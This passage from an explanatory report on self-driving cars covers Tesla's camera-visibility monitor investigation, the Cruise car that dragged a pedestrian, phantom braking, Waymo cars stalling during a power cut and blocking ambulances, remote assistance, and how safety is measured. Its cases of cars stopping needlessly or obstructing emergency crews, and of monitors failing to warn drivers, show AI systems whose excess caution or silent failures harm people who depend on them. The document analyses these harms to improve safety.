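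Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for an officer's hand signals. A signal to stop still applies when a truck passes between the officer and the car, but software that acts only on the objects it currently detects may drop the instruction once the officer is hidden. This would resemble the Tempe crash, where the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her label. That Waymo's software worked this way is an inference, but the example shows why a cautious car needs to remember its reason for stopping, since a hazard may remain after the car stops detecting it.

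### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so a human driver must watch the road and intervene when necessary. It relies on cameras to detect what is ahead. Tesla previously also used radar, but began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also added a runtime monitor for poor camera visibility, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system.

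The monitor is supposed to detect when glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions have impaired the cameras, and then warn the driver. NHTSA excludes conditions that the car can clear, such as rain with its wipers or darkness with its headlights. Without a warning, the driver may have no way to tell that the software is performing poorly, because the car can keep steering smoothly through fog while its cameras miss a stopped vehicle.

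The warning also has to come early. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph) towards a stationary vehicle on a dry road, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The car covers 37.5 metres before the brakes take hold and about 45.5 metres while stopping, or 83 metres in total. The driver needs the warning at least 3.3 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle at that speed. Drivers who have been relying on the system may need longer, because they first have to work out what is wrong.

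If fog limits the view to 60 metres, a warning about the stopped vehicle would come too late at that speed. A warning about the fog could come much earlier, because the fog is visible before any obstacle is. The driver or the car could then slow to about 20 metres per second (45 mph), at which the same driver could just stop within 60 metres. Monitoring the quality of the camera's view can therefore give an earlier warning than waiting for a dangerous object to appear in it.

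### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility. By 18 March 2026, when it published *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency had identified nine such crashes, which involved one death and one injury.

NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes that emerged from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The cameras may have caused both failures, because if glare hides a vehicle from the obstacle-detection software, a monitor that uses the same images may also have too little information to detect the problem. A radar would have given the car a second view of the road to compare with the camera images.

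Tesla employees may have discussed the limits of using cameras alone internally. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked for all material related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered particularly relevant to those limits. The title is suggestive, but it isn't evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

Tesla has updated the monitor. It began developing the update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which implies that it would have made no difference in the other six. "Affected" could mean only an earlier warning, so three isn't an estimate of crashes prevented.

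In April 2025, Tesla announced another change, which it calls direct photon counting and said eliminated the loss of camera vision in glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had introduced the change or which cars had it. Even if the change handles glare as described, fog and dust are a different problem because they block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

### Why a monitor might stay silent

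In July, NHTSA asked for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert from Tesla's monitor, and for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data used to train and test it. These questions suggest that the monitor is a learned classifier that raises an alert when its score passes a threshold. If so, the monitor may itself fail in situations that are rare in its training data. For example, a monitor trained mostly on fog may not react to a dust storm, and the driver would get no warning.

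As with other monitors, choosing a threshold that reduces false alarms can mean missing more hazards. NHTSA asked Tesla about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they caused. It also asked whether those changes had made the monitor miss more real cases. The answers could show whether Tesla had made the car less cautious to make it more comfortable, but the questions alone do not establish this.

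In 2024, Tesla also made the "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA has asked why. A quieter alert may annoy drivers less when it is false, which could stop them from learning to ignore it. But a driver looking out of the window may not notice a yellow message without a chime.

NHTSA asked for four intervals that together determine how much time a driver gets:

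1. from when the fog, glare or dust first comes into view to when the system recognises it
2. from recognition to the decision to stay on or switch off
3. from first detection to the alert
4. from the alert to the system switching off

A monitor could be accurate by the usual measures and still fail because these intervals are too long. If a car moving at 25 metres per second takes two seconds to recognise fog and another second to show an alert, it will travel 75 metres before the driver knows about the problem. The agency also asked whether the car brakes or slows before it switches off. Slowing down would give the driver more time and wouldn't depend on the driver noticing the alert.

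### What the driver expects

A supervising driver is supposed to make up for anything the monitor misses. NHTSA thinks the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene. The agency therefore asked Tesla about public statements that might lead drivers to expect too much. One Tesla post stated that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". A footnote on Tesla's website does state that the driver must actively supervise.

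In another post, Tesla said its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and concluded that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". At that rate, the fleet would cover a billion miles in about five days. This is an enormous advantage in collecting examples, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because many rare situations could still be unrecorded after that much driving. Fog and glare aren't rare, so a lack of recordings probably doesn't fully explain these crashes.

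Nine crashes aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because NHTSA has not published how far the roughly 2.4 million cars under investigation drove with FSD in poor visibility. Its list also includes only crashes, not trips on which the monitor warned the driver in time and the driver took over. The true number of crashes may be higher, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling kept the company from identifying them consistently.

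In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall or end without one. The July letter gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. At that point, the agency still described the monitor's failure as an "alleged defect".

### Why the failures need different repairs

In San Antonio, the car detected the danger but responded too weakly. At least some of the cars on closed freeways did not recognise the scene. In the Tesla crashes, the monitor either failed to warn the driver or did so too late. Because these failures differed, an improvement that would have helped in one case might have done almost nothing in another.

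Improving the weaker step, whether detection or response, can help much more than improving the stronger one, as some invented percentages illustrate. If a car detects 90% of impassable floods but stops for only half of those it detects, it stops for 45% of all impassable floods. Raising detection to 99% would increase this only to 49.5%, while stopping for 90% of the detected floods would increase it to 81%. If a monitor detects only 20% of dangerous fog and drivers respond in time to 90% of its warnings, they are protected in 18% of cases. A clearer alert that raised their response to 99% would increase this only to 19.8%, while a monitor that detected 80% of the fog would increase it to 72%.

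| Weak point | Change likely to help | Change unlikely to help by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects deep water but drives on | Stop or turn round unless there is good evidence that the water is shallow | A more sensitive flood detector |
| The car doesn't recognise a closed lane | Better recognition, and current information about closures | A rule to slow down in recognised construction zones |
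| The car recognises a closed lane but enters it to avoid another hazard | Give closed lanes more weight in the planner | Better detection of cones |
| The monitor doesn't notice that the cameras are impaired | An independent sensor, or a better-trained monitor | A louder alert |

The failures also differ in how easily engineers can find more of them. If a car detects a flood and drives on, its records should contain both the detection and the decision. Waymo could search its fleet's records for similar events, including those in which the water turned out to be shallow. A monitor that fails to raise an alert creates no such record, so engineers may learn about the failure only after a crash or by searching the camera images again with a better monitor. For closed freeways, they can compare cars' routes with road agencies' lists of planned closures, although this would miss a lane that police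 had closed at short notice.

The companies also had different ways to limit the danger while they looked for a fix. Waymo decides where its cars may go, so it could restrict its entire fleet within a day, as it did after the San Antonio flood. Tesla drivers decide whether to use FSD in fog. Tesla could disable FSD in poor visibility, but the car would first have to detect the poor visibility, unless Tesla relied on outside information such as weather reports.

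## When does caution cause harm, and can remote helpers limit it?

Most of the deployed cars that came to regulators' attention were not cautious enough. But slowing, stopping and pulling over can also hurt people, sometimes people far from the car. In San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, badly worsened a woman's injuries by carrying out a manoeuvre that its designers intended as a safety measure.

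### Pulling over with a person under the car

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two reports that Cruise commissioned on the crash, a legal one and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light. A woman crossing the road ahead of them against her signal passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in front of the Cruise car.

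| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders braking | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
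| 1.78 | It stops, with the woman underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The car was not cautious enough before the impact. It sped up while the pedestrian was in its lane because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Exponent found that the car could still have avoided her by braking as soon as she came back into the lane.

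The car's next maneuver was a failed attempt at caution. It stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then headed for the side of the road to reach a minimal risk condition. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the errors Exponent blamed: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's own location wrong. It had classified the crash as a side impact, and clearing the lane would have been reasonable after a minor one.

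The car dragged her about 20 feet, or 6 metres. Her body's resistance made a front wheel spin, and the software stopped the car when it detected the slip. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. This check on the car's own motion limited the harm, although the software never identified the cause of the slip. One of the car's cameras had her lower legs in view throughout.

Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should locate every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who may be underneath it, before it moves. He also recommends that the car wait briefly for remote help. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, a 2024 follow-up, concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving.

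Such a wait costs little. If it lasts ten seconds and delays 20 people whose time is worth $20 an hour, it costs $1.11, and it would happen only after a collision. Koopman suspects that Cruise chose to move its cars quickly because the public had criticised them for blocking traffic. If he is right, an attempt to reduce one harm of caution made another worse. His account relies on reports that Cruise paid for and partly redacted, so it may be more favourable to the company than one based on a fully independent investigation.

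### Braking for nothing

A car can also cause a crash by braking for a hazard that isn't there, which engineers call phantom braking. The perception system may mistake a shadow for an obstacle, or the car may wrongly predict that another vehicle will move into its path.

Even a low rate of such errors matters in a large fleet. Suppose the software brakes hard for no reason once in 300 hours of driving. A private owner who drives for an hour a day would experience this about once a year. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each drive 12 hours a day would brake this way 120 times a day, often with somebody close behind.

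In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, reports that by May 2022 the agency had received 758 complaints of phantom braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. She also writes that self-driving cars appeared to be in rear-end collisions at roughly twice the rate of human-driven cars.

Neither figure measures phantom braking directly. Owners' complaints don't give a rate per mile, and the car may have braked for a real hazard that the owner didn't notice. The collision rates may not be directly comparable, because robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that human drivers often don't, and robotaxis do much of their driving in dense traffic. The figures are also from 2022 and 2023, so they don't describe current software. Still, they make it hard to blame only drivers who follow too closely, as some experts first did.

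Cummings describes a June 2022 crash to which braking clearly contributed. A Cruise car braked hard halfway through a left turn and stopped in the intersection. It had predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to turn. The Prius went straight and hit the Cruise car, injuring people in both cars. Completing the turn would probably have been safer than stopping in the Prius's path.

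Engineers can reduce needless braking by requiring more evidence before the car reacts, but this can delay a necessary stop, as it did in Tempe. A gentle early slowdown is therefore often the better response to weak evidence.

### When every path looks dangerous

A planner may also stop because it can't find any path that it counts as safe. Take two pedestrians who are chatting 8 metres apart, on either side of a car's route through a shared street. If each could walk in any direction at 1.5 metres per second, the gap that is certain to stay clear after t seconds is:

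clear gap = 8 − 3t metres

A car that needs 3 metres of width can rely on this gap for only about 1.7 seconds. If it stops 10 metres short of the pedestrians, it can't start again and get past them in that time. The planner will therefore reject the path for as long as the pedestrians stay there, even if neither moves.

The roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. More accurate predictions would help with the two pedestrians, who are probably going to stay put. But they argued that accuracy alone isn't enough. When a row of people walks towards a robot, it finds no gap even if it correctly predicts where each person would go in its absence. In practice, people step aside for one another, and often for a robot.

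Their reply was to predict everyone's movements together, including the robot's own. In simplified form:

weight of a combination of paths = likelihood of each path by itself, multiplied together × a factor close to 0 if any of the paths collide

The same idea applies to a car trying to merge in front of another driver. In an invented example, the car's goal gives merging a weight of 0.9 and waiting a weight of 0.1. Considered separately, the other driver has an 80% chance of keeping the same speed and a 20% chance of making room.

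| Car | Other driver | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | Keeps speed | 0.72 × 0 = 0 | 0% |
| Merges | Makes room | 0.18 | 64% |
| Waits | Keeps speed | 0.08 | 29% |
| Waits | Makes room | 0.02 | 7% |

A planner that treats the driver's choice as fixed has an 80% chance of finding the gap closed, so it waits. The joint model favours merging because it assumes the driver will respond.

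In 2013, Trautman and colleagues reported 488 test runs of a robot in a crowded university cafeteria. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that did. Modeling cooperation also made the robot less likely to get stuck. But the robot moved at walking pace among people who could easily step aside, and a mistake by a car at 45 mph would do much more damage.

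The 64% in the merging example also depends heavily on the car's own goal of merging, which is not evidence about the other driver. A car that relied on that figure could try to force its way in, expecting a gap that never opens. It should start with something it can undo, such as signalling and drifting towards the line, and go further only if the other driver slows down. It should not expect a deer or a small child to cooperate in this way.

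### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's cars are meant to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote helper a request to confirm that it could go. With so many signals out, these requests arrived faster than the helpers could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

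KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars were stuck for at least two minutes. The Voice of San Francisco instead counts almost 1,600 stoppages. A count of stoppages seems more likely than a count of cars, because Waymo had only about 3,000 cars across all its cities and one car could stall several times.

Delays can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than remote helpers can answer them. Suppose 70 helpers each need 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 210 a minute. At 180 requests a minute, cars seldom wait long. At 300 a minute, the backlog grows by 90 every minute. After ten minutes, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one will take more than four minutes to reach a helper. Staffing for average demand fails during a power cut because all the cars in an area become uncertain at the same moment.

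Some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if helpers deal with each car separately.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was much smaller and had found them adequate in smaller power cuts. Its remedy was to tell the cars about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This information can greatly reduce a car's uncertainty about whether a signal is dark. Suppose on a normal day a signal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dark, and a car has the same chance of failing to see a light that is on. If the car sees no light, the two explanations are about equally likely, and asking for help is wise. If the car knows that 90% of the signals in the area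 have lost power, the chance that this one is dark rises to about 99.999%.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents and set up a way to rank problems by urgency. But Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or when the extra capacity would be ready, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

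### Ambulances and fire engines

During the power cut, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and first responders moved at least two of these. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's phone line for first responders. Starting in July 2026, a California law requires such lines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds.

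Similar incidents have happened without a power cut. KQED mentions a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin the day before the hearing. In Dallas, a deputy constable had to climb into an empty Waymo car and drive it out of the way of crews responding to a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, 2026). Texas has since adopted rules that require robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

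In July 2026, NHTSA told developers to fix a problem that its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes as a "clear pattern" of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares and smoke. Only some of this is excessive caution, since a car that drives into a fire scene isn't cautious enough. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". If the training data includes too few of them, they may still be edge cases in Koopman's sense, which would explain the failures but not excuse them.

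These accounts show a harm that crash statistics miss. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance by 40 minutes, the patient may suffer badly even though there was no collision. The accounts don't show how often robotaxis obstruct emergency crews per mile, or whether human drivers do so less often.

### What a remote helper does

Remote assistance should limit all these harms, because a person can often see at once why a car is stuck. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it, and they described similar routines. Motional, for example, wrote that when a car meets an unusual obstruction, it stops and sends a helper a view of the scene with a proposed plan. The helper can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. The car checks that the path is clear before it moves.

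The table combines the letters with delays from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies.

| Company | What helpers can do | Typical one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 milliseconds |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 to the helper, 80 back |
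| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Change the car's path; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |

A delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote steering dangerous. The same delay matters much less when a stopped car is waiting for a remote helper's answer, because the helper needs far longer than that to understand the scene.

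According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 helpers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of them work in the Philippines. That many helpers can be enough on an ordinary day because most exchanges last only seconds, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before a helper replies. Outsiders can't check how much the cars depend on their helpers, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often cars ask for help.

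The companies say the car remains in control. Aurora (2026) writes that its trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to follow it, and that a truck whose request goes unanswered will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo adds that its cars may request help even when they could confidently proceed. Koopman disagrees that this help is optional. He thinks robotaxis are not yet viable for general use without remote helpers, and he sets four conditions for remote help to be safe.

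### Koopman's four conditions

A car has to recognize when it needs help, which Koopman considers a huge technical challenge because learned models tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. The Cruise car connected to its remote helpers automatically but didn't wait for them, because its software had found an ordinary explanation for the crash. A lower threshold for requesting help would catch more such mistakes, but the power cut showed that requesting it too readily can also cause problems. The threshold should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A car that may have hit a person should always wait for an answer, while one at a dark traffic light in a known power cut usually doesn't need to request help.

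The helper also has to understand the scene, which may require knowing what happened before the request. Koopman's examples include a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back, and a person on the ground who may have tripped or been struck. In the Cruise crash, helpers saw the woman on the car's bonnet and heard the bumps, yet Cruise first recorded a minor collision based on their reports and took two hours to upgrade it to a major one. The investigation didn't explain why, so the cause may have been poor communication rather than a poor view of the scene.

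Remote helpers need enough time to understand a scene and enough control over the car to act. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, but the Cruise car dragged the woman for only seven seconds. San Francisco's fire department says remote helpers sometimes can't move a stalled car. Waymo has a tool that lets specialists move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla's helpers have more control. Driving a car remotely could clear an ambulance's path sooner, but the helper would be relying on delayed video, and a hacker who broke into the system might be able to drive the car too. Aurora cites the hacking risk as a reason for not building in remote control.

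Finally, helpers must seldom make mistakes, because the car often can't correct them. The companies say their cars reject unsafe advice. This is plausible when a helper suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist in it, but much less so when the car asks a question because it couldn't determine the answer itself. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin asked whether a school bus's signals were active, received the wrong answer, and had no better information with which to reject it. The senator's office cites this case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances.

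If a fleet's cars sent remote helpers 30,000 questions a day and the helpers got one in 1,000 wrong, they would give 30 wrong answers a day. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody outside the companies knows the actual number of questions or the error rate. The companies train and audit their helpers, but they differ in how they guard against tiredness. May Mobility's helpers work shifts of less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts.

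### When nobody answers

A car also needs a safe way to wait if no helper is available. Cummings describes a traffic jam that formed when 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's operations centre. More helpers would not have solved that problem. A major earthquake could knock out traffic signals, block roads and cut the mobile network at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand some proof after the power cut that robotaxis will handle an earthquake properly.

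Where a car waits matters as much as how long it waits. A car that needs help with a dark traffic signal could pull up at the kerb before the intersection and contact a remote helper from there, which would leave room for a fire engine to pass. After a collision with a person, a car should stay where it is, even if that blocks the road.

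## How can anyone show that a car is cautious enough?

The same self-driving car can be too hesitant at a dark traffic signal and too bold at a row of cones, so evidence about its caution has to cover both mistakes. Most attempts to collect that evidence start with boldness, by counting injuries per mile.

### What miles can prove

Suppose a fleet has driven N miles without a death. It may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, then:

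chance of N miles without a death = (1 − F)^N ≈ e^(−FN)

This chance drops to 5% when F × N is about 3 (more exactly, 2.996). If F were higher than 3 ÷ N, such a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3 ÷ N the 95% upper bound on the rate.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to US roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At two million miles a week, Waymo's pace in October 2025, the same distance would take a little over two and a half years.

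The 275 million mile requirement assumes no deaths. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which Kalra and Paddock calculate would take 8.8 billion miles for cars about as safe as human drivers. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, just under four million miles without an injury would be enough.

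All these figures assume that the last mile is like the first. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, as saying that the inference holds only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

Self-driving software changes often. If a company that drives two million miles a week releases a new version every month, each version covers fewer than nine million miles. Even if no one died, those miles alone would show only that the version's death rate is below about 34 per 100 million miles, some 30 times the human rate. Miles driven by earlier versions are still some evidence, since much of the software carries over. But an update can break behaviour that used to be correct, as when Waymo's August 2025 release made its cars pass school buses.

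A new city also weakens the inference, because its roads, weather and habits differ. In the benchmark Waymo uses, human drivers in San Francisco have almost four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that allowing self-driving cars on the road before there is proof they are safe might help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, but that a crash by a car that wasn't ready could provoke a backlash and stop the industry.

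### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. At the 2013 national death rate, about three people would have died over that distance. That is too few for a useful comparison, so Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. The table shows its figures for Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

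| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32% that NHTSA estimates go unreported to police. It doesn't adjust for unreported crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so it may understate its advantage in those categories.

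The 95% figure is based on only three crashes. If we treat the human rate as exact, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from an 85% reduction to a 99% one. For all injury crashes, it runs from 79% to 85%. Waymo classes a crash as serious only if there is a police report, so missing reports could affect the estimate. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

Front-to-rear crashes improved least and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. They include crashes in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead and crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo car from behind. Needless braking by the Waymo car could explain some of the crashes in which it was hit from behind, but so could drivers following too closely, and these totals don't distinguish between the two causes.

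The comparison leaves out several things that matter for rare situations. It covers only surface streets, and none of the five areas gets much snow. It also counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. If a driver swerved around a stalled robotaxi and hit a cyclist, the crash would not count. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the car drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data for a local benchmark of sober, attentive drivers.

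Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Outsiders can check the current figures against public crash reports but depend on Waymo for the mileage.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, supports the general result but criticizes the data. The federal database was designed mainly for tracking defects, and companies have to report crashes to it but not miles. Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates. The institute isn't entirely independent of Waymo, which lists it as a safety research partner.

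### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly at school buses and closed freeways. The 24 closed-lane incidents of 2026 led to no reported collisions, so they would not have raised the crash totals even if the comparison had covered freeways. Nor do the totals rise when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone or delays an ambulance.

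Even a failure that injures people can barely change the total number of injury crashes. Suppose one situation comes up once in a million miles, the car handles it wrongly half the time, and one mistake in 100 injures somebody. Over 271 million miles, the car would make about 136 mistakes and cause one or two injury crashes. Waymo's total would rise from 183 to about 184, and the reduction would still be 82%. If human drivers got the same situation wrong once in 1,000 times, the car would get it wrong 500 times as often as they do.

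The 82% would still mean that far fewer people got hurt per mile, even with the school-bus violations. But the average doesn't make those violations acceptable, because they endanger a particular group of children and the company can correct the problem. The average may also change when the fleet moves to a new city. If the situation were 50 times as common there, the same weakness would cause about 68 injury crashes over the same distance.

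Thomas Dietterich, a member of the National Academies committee, told Frueh that machine-learning researchers have focused on average accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems focus on the worst case. A classifier that is 97% accurate is wrong 3% of the time, which is 30 million times the one-in-a-billion error rate that engineers expect of safety-critical systems.

In aviation, engineers usually apply the one-in-a-billion target to catastrophic failures per flight hour. Human drivers also fall short by that measure. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, or 270 times the target rate. Showing by driving alone that a car met the target would take three billion hours without a failure.

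### Testing chosen situations

Engineers can stage dangerous situations in simulation or on a test track instead of waiting for them. A search program might vary a cyclist's speed and the position of a parked van, keep the settings that brought the car closest to a crash, and vary those again. It can find a failure within hours that the fleet might not encounter for years.

Because the search looks for trouble on purpose, its failures don't give a crash rate. To get one, engineers have to correct for how often they staged each situation:

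weight of a test run = frequency of its situation in real traffic ÷ frequency in the test

Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of a passing car once in 10,000 real passes but in half of the simulated ones. A crash in a simulated swerve then counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. Testing is faster this way because 1,000 simulated passes contain 500 swerves, as many as five million real passes would.

Engineers can then add up the expected crashes from different situations. The numbers in this table are invented:

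| Situation | Encounters per 100 million miles | Share that end in a crash | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in closely | 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 |
| A deer runs out at night | 100 | 1 in 20 | 5 |

The deer is the rarest of the three but contributes most of the risk. Its frequency is also the hardest to measure, and if the estimate is off by a factor of three, most of the total risk is off by the same factor.

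The table omits situations that nobody has listed. If these also came up 100 times in 100 million miles and the car crashed in one in ten of them, they would add ten crashes, more than all the listed situations combined. A longer list would still leave some of this risk, because the real distribution of situations has a heavy tail.

Real crashes are one source of test situations. Waymo reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about speeding, drunkenness and inattention, but weaker evidence about rare situations, because the sample contains only situations in which people failed. Few human drivers would mistake a coned-off freeway lane for an open one, so human crashes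 would hardly test for that mistake.

Listing situations works best in a small, controlled domain. The European Commission's 2026 rules for automated parking, which limit the car to 30 km/h, require tests with the smallest road user the system can detect. Testers place this road user in the car's path behind a curve, on a ramp and just past the foot of a ramp, among other positions, and the car must stop each time. A city has many more such places than a car park, along with weather, animals and roadworks.

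### The safety case

Since neither miles nor tests are enough, regulators increasingly ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) explains why such an argument is harder to make for a learned model. Nobody writes the model's rules directly, so engineers can't check them one by one against what they intended. It is also hard to specify everything a system may meet on an open road or railway.

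One method breaks a broad concern into requirements that an assessor can mark as met or not met. For a driverless train, "lack of robustness" might become one requirement for fog and another for heavy rain. The method's developers warn that passing a threshold for one component can create false confidence about the whole system. For example, a fog detector could meet its accuracy target and still raise the alarm too late for the train to stop.

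The international standard ISO 21448 helps engineers organise part of the argument. It deals with harm that can occur when nothing has broken, as when a camera works properly but the software misreads the scene. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A parked van on a wide, empty street | A road worker holding a stop sign |
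| Unknown | An odd event that nobody has listed but the car would handle safely | A hopping kangaroo, before Volvo's tests in Australia |

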